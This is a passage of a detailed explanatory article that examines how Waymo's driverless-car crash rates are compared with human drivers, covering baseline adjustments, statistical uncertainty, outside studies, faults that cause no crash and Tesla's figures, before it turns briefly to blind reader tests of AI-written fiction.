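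The largest correction is for injury crashes that the police never hear about. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo multiplies the recorded human any-injury rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Some correction is clearly necessary, because Waymo has to report every injury that anyone alleges. How large it should be is less certain, because the 32% comes from national insurance data and a telephone survey, and there is some evidence that underreporting varies from place to place. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, for which no estimate exists, or for serious injuries. If people fail to report some of those crashes too, the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo.

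Road type matters because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Waymo's human baseline covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets, where Waymo's cars have done most of their driving. Leaving out freeways raises the human crash rate, so a fleet that drove mainly on freeways would look much safer than it is against such a baseline. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated separate human rates for freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*.

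Risk also varies between streets within one city. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 6 incidents per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. If people drive 20% of their miles in the centre, the city's average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.8. A taxi fleet that drives 60% of its miles in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2, or 4.4. Otherwise, a fleet that was as safe as human drivers on every street would appear to have 57% more incidents per mile than they do.

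Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of weighting. With data up to July 2024, it raised the human rate of crashes with any injury from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles (29%), and the rate of crashes with an airbag deployment from 1.45 to 1.71 (18%).

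The published figures do not adjust for time of day, because the official mileage estimates are annual averages. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues made this adjustment with commercial traffic data in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. Human crash rates were highest between midnight and 4 a.m. On weekends, the rates in those hours reached 2.67 to 6.23 times the overall average, depending on the outcome and place. Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles late at night than human drivers do. People who drove at the same places and times as Waymo's cars would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of the general driving population. Compared with this higher rate, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes, 86% fewer airbag crashes and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 127 million miles.

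Adjusting for time of day is reasonable for a taxi that replaces other late-night trips. However, those hours are dangerous partly because of drunk and tired drivers, whereas a dense street grid is difficult for everyone. Adjusting for time therefore also gives more weight to bad driving in the human baseline.

### Waymo's figures up to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are in crashed vehicles per million miles, and they include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

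| Outcome | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference | Fewer crashes over the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 357 |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 55 |

The percentage and the number of crashes in each row come from the same two rates. For injuries, 0.67/3.77 is about 0.18, so Waymo's rate is 82% lower than the human rate. Over 271.3 million miles, the human rate would produce 271.3 × 3.77, or about 1,023 vehicles in injury crashes, while Waymo's rate produces 271.3 × 0.67, or about 182. The difference of 841 is an estimate of crashes avoided, not an observed count, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the human rate.

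Waymo's rate would still be lower than the human rate without these adjustments, but by less. Without the adjustment for unreported injuries, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would be 74% lower instead of 82%. Removing the location weighting as well would reduce the human rate to about 2.0 and make Waymo's 66% lower, assuming the weighting still adds 29%, as it did in 2024.

Waymo produces these figures itself, using a method its researchers published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Outsiders can check much of the work because the company publishes its mileage in each map cell of each city and a list linking each crash it counts to a federal report. But the mileage comes only from Waymo, and no national rule requires operators to report it.

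Percentages for single cities need more care than the overall figures because the human baseline varies much more between cities than Waymo's rate does. Waymo's any-injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human baseline ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's cars have 71% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 90% fewer in San Francisco, even though Waymo's rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

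### How certain a small count can be

The serious-injury rate of 0.01 represents about three crashes. With slightly different luck, the same cars might have had one or six.

For rare events that happen independently of one another, statisticians use the Poisson distribution. If a fleet would have λ crashes on average over a given distance, the probability that it has exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

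Waymo uses this formula to put a 95% confidence interval around each crash rate. For three crashes, the interval runs from about 0.6, the value of λ at which three or more crashes would have a probability of 2.5%, to about 8.8, the value at which three or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. That range is wide, but people driving the same distance would have had about 58 such crashes, so even 8.8 would be a reduction of 85%.

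Larger counts give narrower intervals. The roughly 180 injury crashes put the reduction between about 79% and 85%, if the human rate is correct.

A count of zero crashes can be weak evidence of safety when few crashes were expected. Waymo's table shows 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have had none in 8.6 million miles. At the human rate, there would be only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have a 15% chance of having none.

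This uncertainty comes mostly from the smaller driverless fleet, so reducing it requires more driverless miles. Waymo showed this using an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human mileage in the comparison exceeded 100 million, adding more made almost no difference to the interval. Deaths are even rarer than airbag crashes, and Waymo does not yet have enough mileage to compare them separately.

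Confidence intervals account only for chance. If the true share of unreported injury crashes is 20% rather than 32%, every comparison of crashes involving any injury shifts in the same direction, and data from more miles will not reveal the error.

### Which crashes become rarer

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, examined 56.7 million rider-only miles up to January 2025 and sorted the crashes into 11 types. Waymo's rates of injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes were all below the human rates by statistically significant margins. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Its rates of injury crashes involving cyclists, motorcyclists, pedestrians or a single vehicle were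 also significantly lower.

None of the 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase. For the rarest types, this is weak evidence that there was no increase, because a moderate one could easily go undetected in a handful of crashes.

Waymo's figures up to June 2026 show the same pattern with more data. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. Rear-end injury crashes fell much less, to 88 from an expected 169, and now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. This count includes crashes in which a Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead and crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo, so the 48% reduction does not measure how often the automated car failed to stop.

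### The Insurance Institute's study

Teoh and colleagues, whose 64 crashes and 68% reduction appeared above, did not make Waymo's adjustments for unreported crashes or for where its cars drive. They started with all federal reports on automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents. They excluded about a quarter because these were not real crashes, did not happen on public roads, or happened while a person was driving. That left 736 with usable descriptions.

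The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. This test accounts for both the low federal threshold and people's habit of not reporting crashes. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable. A crash was usually not counted as reportable if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they reached a decision. They classed 80 crashes as reportable and 79 as "maybe".

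Such judgements are subjective, but some evidence suggests these were sensible. According to the federal data, police were involved in 68% of the crashes that the researchers called reportable, 42% of those they called maybe reportable and 16% of the rest. Jang had a language model apply a written version of a similar test to the federal reports. It classed 26.8% of the crashes as reportable or maybe reportable, fairly close to the researchers' 21.6%.

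The 64 driverless Waymo crashes consist of 25 that the researchers classed as reportable and 39 that might have been. Counting all 64 was the cautious choice. With only the 25, Waymo's rate would have been about 0.5 crashes per million miles, or 88% below the human rate instead of 68%. The choice of which crashes to count adds more uncertainty than chance does, since the confidence interval around the 68% figure runs from 60% to 75%.

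In this study, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same as the company's own estimate of 82%. The two methods make very different assumptions, so their agreement is good evidence that the reduction is real. The study is not entirely independent, though, because it takes Waymo's mileage from Kusano and colleagues.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a rate 4% higher than the human rate in Austin, but that figure comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles. At the human rate, there would be 1.9 crashes over that distance. By the Poisson method, two crashes are compatible with a rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate, so the Austin result provides almost no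 evidence about safety there.

David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers", but warned that the current data were inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion. Reading every report by hand becomes impractical as fleets grow. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the government keep one clear record per crash and require every operator to report its mileage by month and location.

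### Why San Francisco shows both 35% and 90%

The institute's results and Waymo's seem to conflict most in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the institute found 35% fewer crashes of all reportable kinds. The institute's study also includes an injury figure for the city, which shows where most of the difference comes from.

| | Teoh and colleagues, all reportable crashes | Teoh and colleagues, injury crashes | Waymo, any injury |
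|---|---|---|---|
| Period | To December 2024 | To December 2024 | To June 2026 |
| Waymo miles | 16.0 million | 16.0 million | 82.4 million |
| Waymo rate | 1.56 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Human rate | 2.40 | 1.28 | 6.71 |
| Difference | 35% fewer | 76% fewer | 90% fewer |

Waymo's advantage rises from 35% for all reportable crashes to 76% for injury crashes, which closes most of the gap with no change in the researchers, the years or the area. One reason may be that Waymo's remaining crashes are mild. Another is that California's police data, according to Waymo's release notes, systematically miss crashes that only damage property. The institute's numbers fit this explanation. Injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area, but 41% in Austin, where the damage threshold is also $1,000. If the police records leave out many minor human crashes, the human rate of 2.40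 is too low and the 35% understates Waymo's advantage. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, an otherwise critical article, also suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the weak result.

The rest of the gap comes mainly from the human baseline, which is more than five times as high in Waymo's version. Adjusting the institute's 1.28 for unreported injury crashes would raise it to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. The institute's baseline includes drivers in Oakland and the surrounding area, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in San Francisco during those years. Waymo's baseline also gives the most weight to the streets its cars use most, and dense streets tend to have more crashes.

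The rate for Waymo's cars is also higher in the company's figures than in the institute's, at 0.67 against 0.31. The company counts every alleged injury, including some that the institute's researchers thought nobody would have reported. The difference in dates may also matter, since Waymo drove about four-fifths of its San Francisco miles after the institute's study ended.

The 35% reduction is also uncertain because it rests on 25 crashes, and the Poisson interval around that count allows for a reduction of anywhere from 4% to 58%. The official estimate of human mileage is uncertain too. It rose from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues think may reflect a data error or a change in state reporting. If the true mileage was the same in both years, Waymo's 2024 reduction in San Francisco was about 46% instead of 31%.

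For injuries on the streets where Waymo operates, the company's baseline is in principle the better match, because Oakland's drivers face different roads. But that baseline depends on more adjustments, and the two human baselines for the same city differ fivefold, which is a reason not to treat 90% as precise. Waymo's figure is still 48% lower in the least favourable comparison, between its broad injury count of 0.67 and the institute's unadjusted human rate of 1.28.

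### Comparing crashes without mileage

Nobody outside the companies can calculate crash rates for operators that do not publish their miles. Jang's study instead compares each crash type's share of all crashes between automated cars and human drivers. This method needs no mileage data, so it can include every operator that reports to NHTSA, but it cannot show whether an operator crashes more or less often than people. A fleet could have a small share of one crash type only because it has so many crashes of another.

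For 2021 to 2024, Jang compared 828 reported crashes of automated cars with a national sample of police-reported human crashes, using a language model to classify the automated cars' crashes by type from the companies' descriptions. Whichever definition of a reportable crash Jang used, two types made up a smaller share of crashes among driverless cars than among human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 23% to 46% of the human share, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 19% to 56% of the human share. Both results fit the large reductions that Kusano and colleagues found at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

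The first result is less certain than the second. The federal data do not record which way each car was heading, so Jang could not check directly how often the model recognised a turn across another vehicle's path. The model would have had to miss more than half of these crashes to account for the whole difference. Jang could check the model on single-vehicle crashes, and it tended to count too many, so the true share is probably even lower.

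Jang also compared how often cars struck and were struck in rear-end crashes, which Waymo's front-to-rear total does not separate. Each two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio across all human drivers is 1. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio was 0.12 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one strike for every eight times another vehicle struck them. Teoh and colleagues found a similar imbalance in crash rates per mile. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often, although the second reduction was not statistically significant.

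The ratio would exaggerate the difference if automated cars drove in ways that made them more likely to be rear-ended, for example by braking abruptly. Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact, but those data cannot rule it out.

The companies' descriptions did not reliably indicate which vehicle hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model identified only 7 of these from the text. Jang attributes this to how operators word their reports, and therefore calculated the ratio from the points of contact. Without the largest operator, the ratio was 0.14, but so few crashes remained that the interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

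## What do crash rates leave out?

Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but deaths are too rare to compare over the distance driven so far. Crash rates also leave out driving faults that cause no collision, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance. Nearly all the published rates cover a single company's cars on one type of road.

### How many miles a verdict on deaths requires

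The simplest case is a fleet that has never had a fatal crash. If its true rate is λ deaths per mile, the Poisson formula gives it a probability of e^(−λn) of driving n miles without a death. To conclude with 95% confidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers, researchers need a distance so long that a fleet with the human rate would have at most a 5% chance of completing it without a death. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, λn has to be about 3, so

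n ≈ 3 / λ

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes n about 275 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives this figure and calculates that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

If a fleet has one death, it must drive farther to show a rate below 1.09, because a fleet with the human rate is more likely to have at most one death than to have none. The same formula gives the shortest distance required for each number of deaths.

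| Deaths so far | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |

How far a fleet will probably have to drive depends on how much safer it really is. Kalra and Paddock estimated this with the formula

n = λ_A × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ_H − λ_A))²

where λ_H is the human rate and λ_A is the fleet's. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles. With 5% fewer deaths it would need 215 billion, because the small difference between the two rates is squared.

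A much safer fleet needs far fewer miles to show that it is safer. The formula is a poor approximation when only a few deaths are expected, but the table can be used instead. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would average about 1.3 deaths in 578 million miles, with an 87% chance of two or fewer. Waymo's total grew by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, to 271.3 million. At that pace, it would reach 578 million around the start of 2028.

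At least three fatal crashes have involved Waymo's driverless cars:

- Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists a fatal collision in San Francisco in January 2025.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, the collision threw the motorcyclist into the path of another car. The federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes the Waymo as slowing down and yielding to a pedestrian.
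- In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The first two deaths happened within the 271.3 million miles. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three would be expected over that distance. If those two deaths are the only ones, the true rate could be anywhere from 92% below the national rate to about 2.4 times as high. This comparison is rough because the national figure includes freeways and motorcycles and counts people killed, not vehicles in fatal crashes. Waymo plans to report deaths separately once it has driven far enough to detect a significant difference.

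Both sides of the comparison also change while the miles accumulate. The national death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer. Waymo's software changes much more often, and the company's published rates combine all versions. A conclusion drawn after 578 million miles would therefore apply to the average of many versions, some no longer in use.

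Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before a public launch, and called for other methods, including simulation and pilot studies. Waymo has since simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but Waymo ran the test itself, and the result depends on how realistically the simulation represents other people's reactions.

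### Empty cars

Driverless taxis often travel empty, for example between riders or on the way to a charging depot. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so its crashes will tend to cause fewer injuries even if it drives no better than a human does.

Jang compared types of crashes, which required no mileage data, and estimated how much empty cars affect the results. Of the 167 driverless crashes in the comparison, about 52% involved an empty car. Someone was injured in 28.1% of the driverless crashes and 65.6% of the human drivers' crashes. In the 80 crashes in which the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 43.8%. Counting only those 80 shrinks the gap with human drivers from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, so empty cars account for about 42% of the original gap.

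The 42% applies to how often a crash causes an injury, so it cannot be subtracted from Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile. By a rough calculation, if all of Waymo's crashes caused injuries as often as those with a passenger, its injury-crash rate would be 1.56 times as high (43.8/28.1), rising from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles. That is still 72% below the human rate of 3.77. The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on a small sample from several operators, and because cars with passengers may travel on different routes and at different speeds from empty ones.

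Waymo accepts that empty cars explain part of its lower injury rate but argues that they are unlikely to explain most of it. Crashes with an airbag deployment, which can happen with nobody inside, are also down by 82%. This is good evidence, especially since the airbag comparison is not adjusted for unreported crashes.

Waymo's cars also had fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (7, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers) and cyclists (9, compared with about 65). Empty seats cannot explain reductions of this size.

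### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims are a check that does not depend on what people report to the police. When a car injures someone or damages their property, that person can claim against the car's liability insurance. Di Lillo and colleagues, in a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human-driven vehicles in the same areas.

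Driverless vehicles had nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Human-driven vehicles would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance, so the driverless rates were 88% and 92% lower. Assuming the human rates are exact, the Poisson method gives a range of 77% to 95% for the reduction in property damage claims and 71% to 99% for injury claims.

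Waymo's cars are newer than the average car on the road, so part of the advantage might come from the vehicle. To test this, the researchers also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so having newer cars explains little of the difference. Together, the two comparisons imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall.

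Unlike crash rates, liability claims depend partly on who was at fault. A driver who runs into the back of a stationary Waymo will usually have a weak claim against Waymo, so such crashes count for less in the claims data. Claims are therefore a better proxy for the harm the car caused, but a worse one for how often people get hurt around it.

Insurers want more data before they change their prices. NAMIC, a trade association of American mutual insurers, says that insurers still need credible data on how often losses occur, how severe they are, what causes them and what repairs cost (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

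One difficulty is predicting claims in a new place. Insurers usually combine a city's own record with the average for all cities:

estimate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises as the city's record grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) estimated Z from 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. Z ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so even the city with the most informative record should get less than half its estimate from its own data. More than 90% of the miles were in three of the four areas, which leaves little basis for predicting claims in a city with different streets or weather.

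### Faults that may cause no crash

A car can drive badly for a long time without hitting anything, and some of the most serious complaints about driverless cars concern where they stop. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12 more a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction. The newsletter concluded that other drivers had caused most of the crashes, and that Waymo's own mistakes were almost always excessive caution, such as stopping in the wrong place or for too long. These conclusions call for some care because they rely mainly on Waymo's descriptions, and Jang found that operators' wording can obscure which vehicle hit the other.

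In one of these crashes, in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. More than two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

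Nothing touched the Waymo, so this crash does not count in the company's comparison with human drivers. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it favours driverless cars if they stop in moving traffic more often than people do. Waymo responds to the concern about unexpected stops by saying that it counts every crash in which another vehicle hits its stopped car. That still leaves out crashes in which drivers hit each other while avoiding the Waymo.

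In Jang's data, automated cars were stationary at the time of a crash more often than human-driven cars. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. Many of these stops may have been proper, but the figures fit the pattern in Understanding AI's review.

An injury count records a crash but not how the car behaved afterwards, and it can be hard to say when a car should stay still. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over the teenager's foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. In San Francisco in 2023, a car from Waymo's former rival Cruise made the opposite mistake. After stopping on top of a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, it pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet.

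Other faults have caused delay or danger without necessarily causing a crash:

- Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. The company issued a recall in December 2025 to fix the problem, but The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports further incidents afterwards.
- A Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026.
- In Miami, a rider reported that a Waymo stopped diagonally across a highway entrance ramp at the edge of its permitted area and stayed there for 45 minutes.

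The Verge Today notes that obstruction of this kind rarely appears in the data that companies must send to the federal government.

Human drivers commit these faults too, but comparable rates for them are mostly missing. American school-bus drivers take part in one-day surveys of illegal passes, but the surveys don't show how many cars met a stopped bus and waited. Suppose human drivers illegally pass one in every 10,000 stopped buses they meet. A fleet with twenty illegal passes would be far worse than human drivers if it had met 1,000 stopped buses, but better if it had met a million. Ambulance delays are even harder to compare, because nobody routinely records how often human drivers cause them.

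Even with such rates, people would disagree about how much bad driving is acceptable when the average is good. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a prominent critic of the industry's safety claims, argued in the 2022 book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that fewer crashes overall are not enough. In his view, a system should also avoid driving negligently and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians. Waymo's large reduction in pedestrian injuries is a strong reply to the concern about shifting risk. On negligence, the company says that its crash statistics are not meant to establish what is safe enough. It makes that judgement before releasing software, through a safety case (a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk).

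Waymo also cites a RAND modelling study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a reason not to demand perfection, but it does not justify leaving a known fault uncorrected.

A car that reacts quickly may still not have been driving carefully enough. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, faster than a human could have. The car was within its 25 mph limit, but it was 40 feet from a 15 mph school zone, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly.

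Regulators can act on such behaviour without waiting for crash rates. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways on 17 November 2026. Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The company's published crash comparison does not cover freeways, so Waymo could not have used it to answer the concern.

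### Where the results apply

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas that get little snow, so neither the driverless miles nor the human baseline includes much winter driving. According to analysts in a *Los Angeles Times* report cited by Quartz, the cars also use only roads that the company has already mapped. The lower crash rate is good evidence about further driving on similar streets, but weak evidence about driving on an icy country road.

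An overall rate can also hide conditions in which automated cars do worse. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 accidents involving automated or driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven ones. Automated vehicles were less likely to have an accident in most matched conditions, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning. The turning result seems to conflict with Jang's finding that a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes involve one vehicle turning across another's path. But Abdel-Aty and Ding included cars with a supervising driver and studied all turns, so the results are not directly comparable.

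Waymo's crash rate reflects the work of people as well as software, because a car in a confusing situation can request information from a remote worker. Waymo says an independent audit found this arrangement consistent with industry practice and with calling the cars autonomous. Including the remote workers makes sense when judging the safety of the taxi service, since they are part of it. But the crash rate is an imperfect guide to what the software could do alone, because it does not show what would have happened without their help.

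A rate per mile also leaves out how many miles people travel. Waymo's effect on total crashes depends on how people would otherwise have travelled. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo could drive about 5.6 miles (1/0.18) for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But a ride that replaces a train journey replaces no human-driven miles, so any crash risk it adds to the roads is extra. Waymo argues that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised total mileage by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic, but this threshold is wrong in general.

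### Companies that cannot be compared

Waymo's American rivals do not publish enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate their crash rates. For 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted 89 reportable or possibly reportable crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox. Counts alone are not enough to judge a company's record, because 10 crashes would be good over 50 million miles but bad over 1 million.

Crash counts are usually missing for driverless cars in China. Apollo Go, a Chinese driverless taxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and a researcher told it that censors remove posts about such incidents. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Human drivers rarely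 all fail at once, and a long-run average crash rate from before that day would have been little help in predicting this kind of failure.

### Why takeovers are a poor substitute

Companies that test cars with a safety driver often count how often the driver takes control. Takeovers are much more common than crashes, so the counts become precise quickly, and engineers can use them to track a car's progress if the routes and the driver's instructions stay the same. But the counts are a poor measure of how well a car drives compared with human drivers.

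The number of times a safety driver takes over depends on the driver as well as the software. Suppose two companies test identical software that would crash once in 100,000 miles without help. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 100 times in that distance. The other tells its drivers to wait until a crash seems likely, and they take over 10 times. The second company appears ten times better, although its software is the same and its testing is probably more dangerous. A company can also reduce takeovers by choosing easier roads.

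Takeovers, in which a safety driver takes control from the car, have no human baseline because an ordinary driver has nobody waiting to take the wheel. To compare the car with human drivers, engineers have to simulate what the car would have done if the safety driver had not intervened, and then count the simulated crashes. The resulting count depends on how accurate the simulation is.

### Tesla's figures

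Tesla's best-known safety comparisons cover cars with a person supervising the software from the driver's seat, so they measure how safely the person and the software drive together. If the software alone would crash ten times in a million miles and the person prevents nine of those crashes, the published rate is one crash per million miles. Supervision may become less reliable as software improves, because monitoring a car that rarely makes mistakes is monotonous.

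For years, Tesla's quarterly reports compared the distance between crashes for drivers using its Autopilot software with a national average. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag or another restraint deployed, while the national average included milder crashes that drivers reported to the police. Human drivers have far fewer airbag crashes than police-reported ones, so this difference alone would make a Tesla look safer than an equally safe car. People also used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average American car.

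A fairer test of the supervised software would compare similar Teslas driven with and without it on the same kinds of road, using one definition of a crash. Tesla's driverless taxis would need a separate comparison, which outsiders cannot make from the company's federal crash reports. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but it redacts almost all the important details, including the description of what happened. Without the mileage, outsiders also cannot tell whether the cars drove safely in the months with no reported injuries or did not drive very far.

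## Do readers prefer human or AI writing in blind tests?

Fiction has no objective measure like a crash rate, so researchers ask readers to compare pairs of texts in blind tests. General readers have chosen AI text more often than human text. Readers trained in creative writing strongly preferred human text when the AI had been given only written instructions, but not when researchers had trained the model on books by the author it was imitating. The best evidence comes from passages of at most 450 words and models from 2024.

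### An experiment with 50 imitated authors

The most detailed study is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2026 version), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon. The researchers preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, nearly all of whom held or were studying for a master of fine arts degree (MFA).

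Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose 50 admired authors, from Ernest Hemingway to Han Kang. For each author, they prepared 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage from the author's work. The task was to write a new version of that passage in the author's style. Three writers attempted each author's passage, for $75 an excerpt and with no time limit.

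The researchers produced the competing AI texts in two ways:

- Prompting: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers. This gave 150 pairs of one human and one AI text.
- Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen texts: the researchers bought the books of 30 living authors, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the passages, leaving out the passage that the writers had to imitate. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with all three human versions, making 90 pairs.

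Some readers chose which text in each pair was better written. Others also saw the original passage and chose which text was closer to it in style. The 28 writers served as trained readers but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain, recruited online. For each pair, three trained readers answered each question, along with 19 general readers for the prompted texts and 21 for the fine-tuned ones. Together they made 10,920 choices. Readers had to explain every choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or used AI to write their explanations.

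| Question | AI method | Trained readers: odds ratio | Trained readers: AI win rate | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | Prompting | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Writing quality | Fine-tuning | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Closeness in style | Prompting | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Closeness in style | Fine-tuning | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

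The averages for prompting combine models with very different results. On quality, trained readers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's text in 43% of comparisons, with a confidence interval of 33% to 54%, which includes an even split. They chose the texts of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro 19% of the time. General readers chose the same GPT-4o excerpts 62% of the time.

### Why 1.87 means 58% and not 65%

The odds ratios in this study are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If readers choose the AI text in a share w of comparisons, the odds of choosing it are w/(1 − w), and the odds of choosing the human text are (1 − w)/w. The paper divides the first by the second:

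OR = [w/(1 − w)] / [(1 − w)/w] = (w/(1 − w))²

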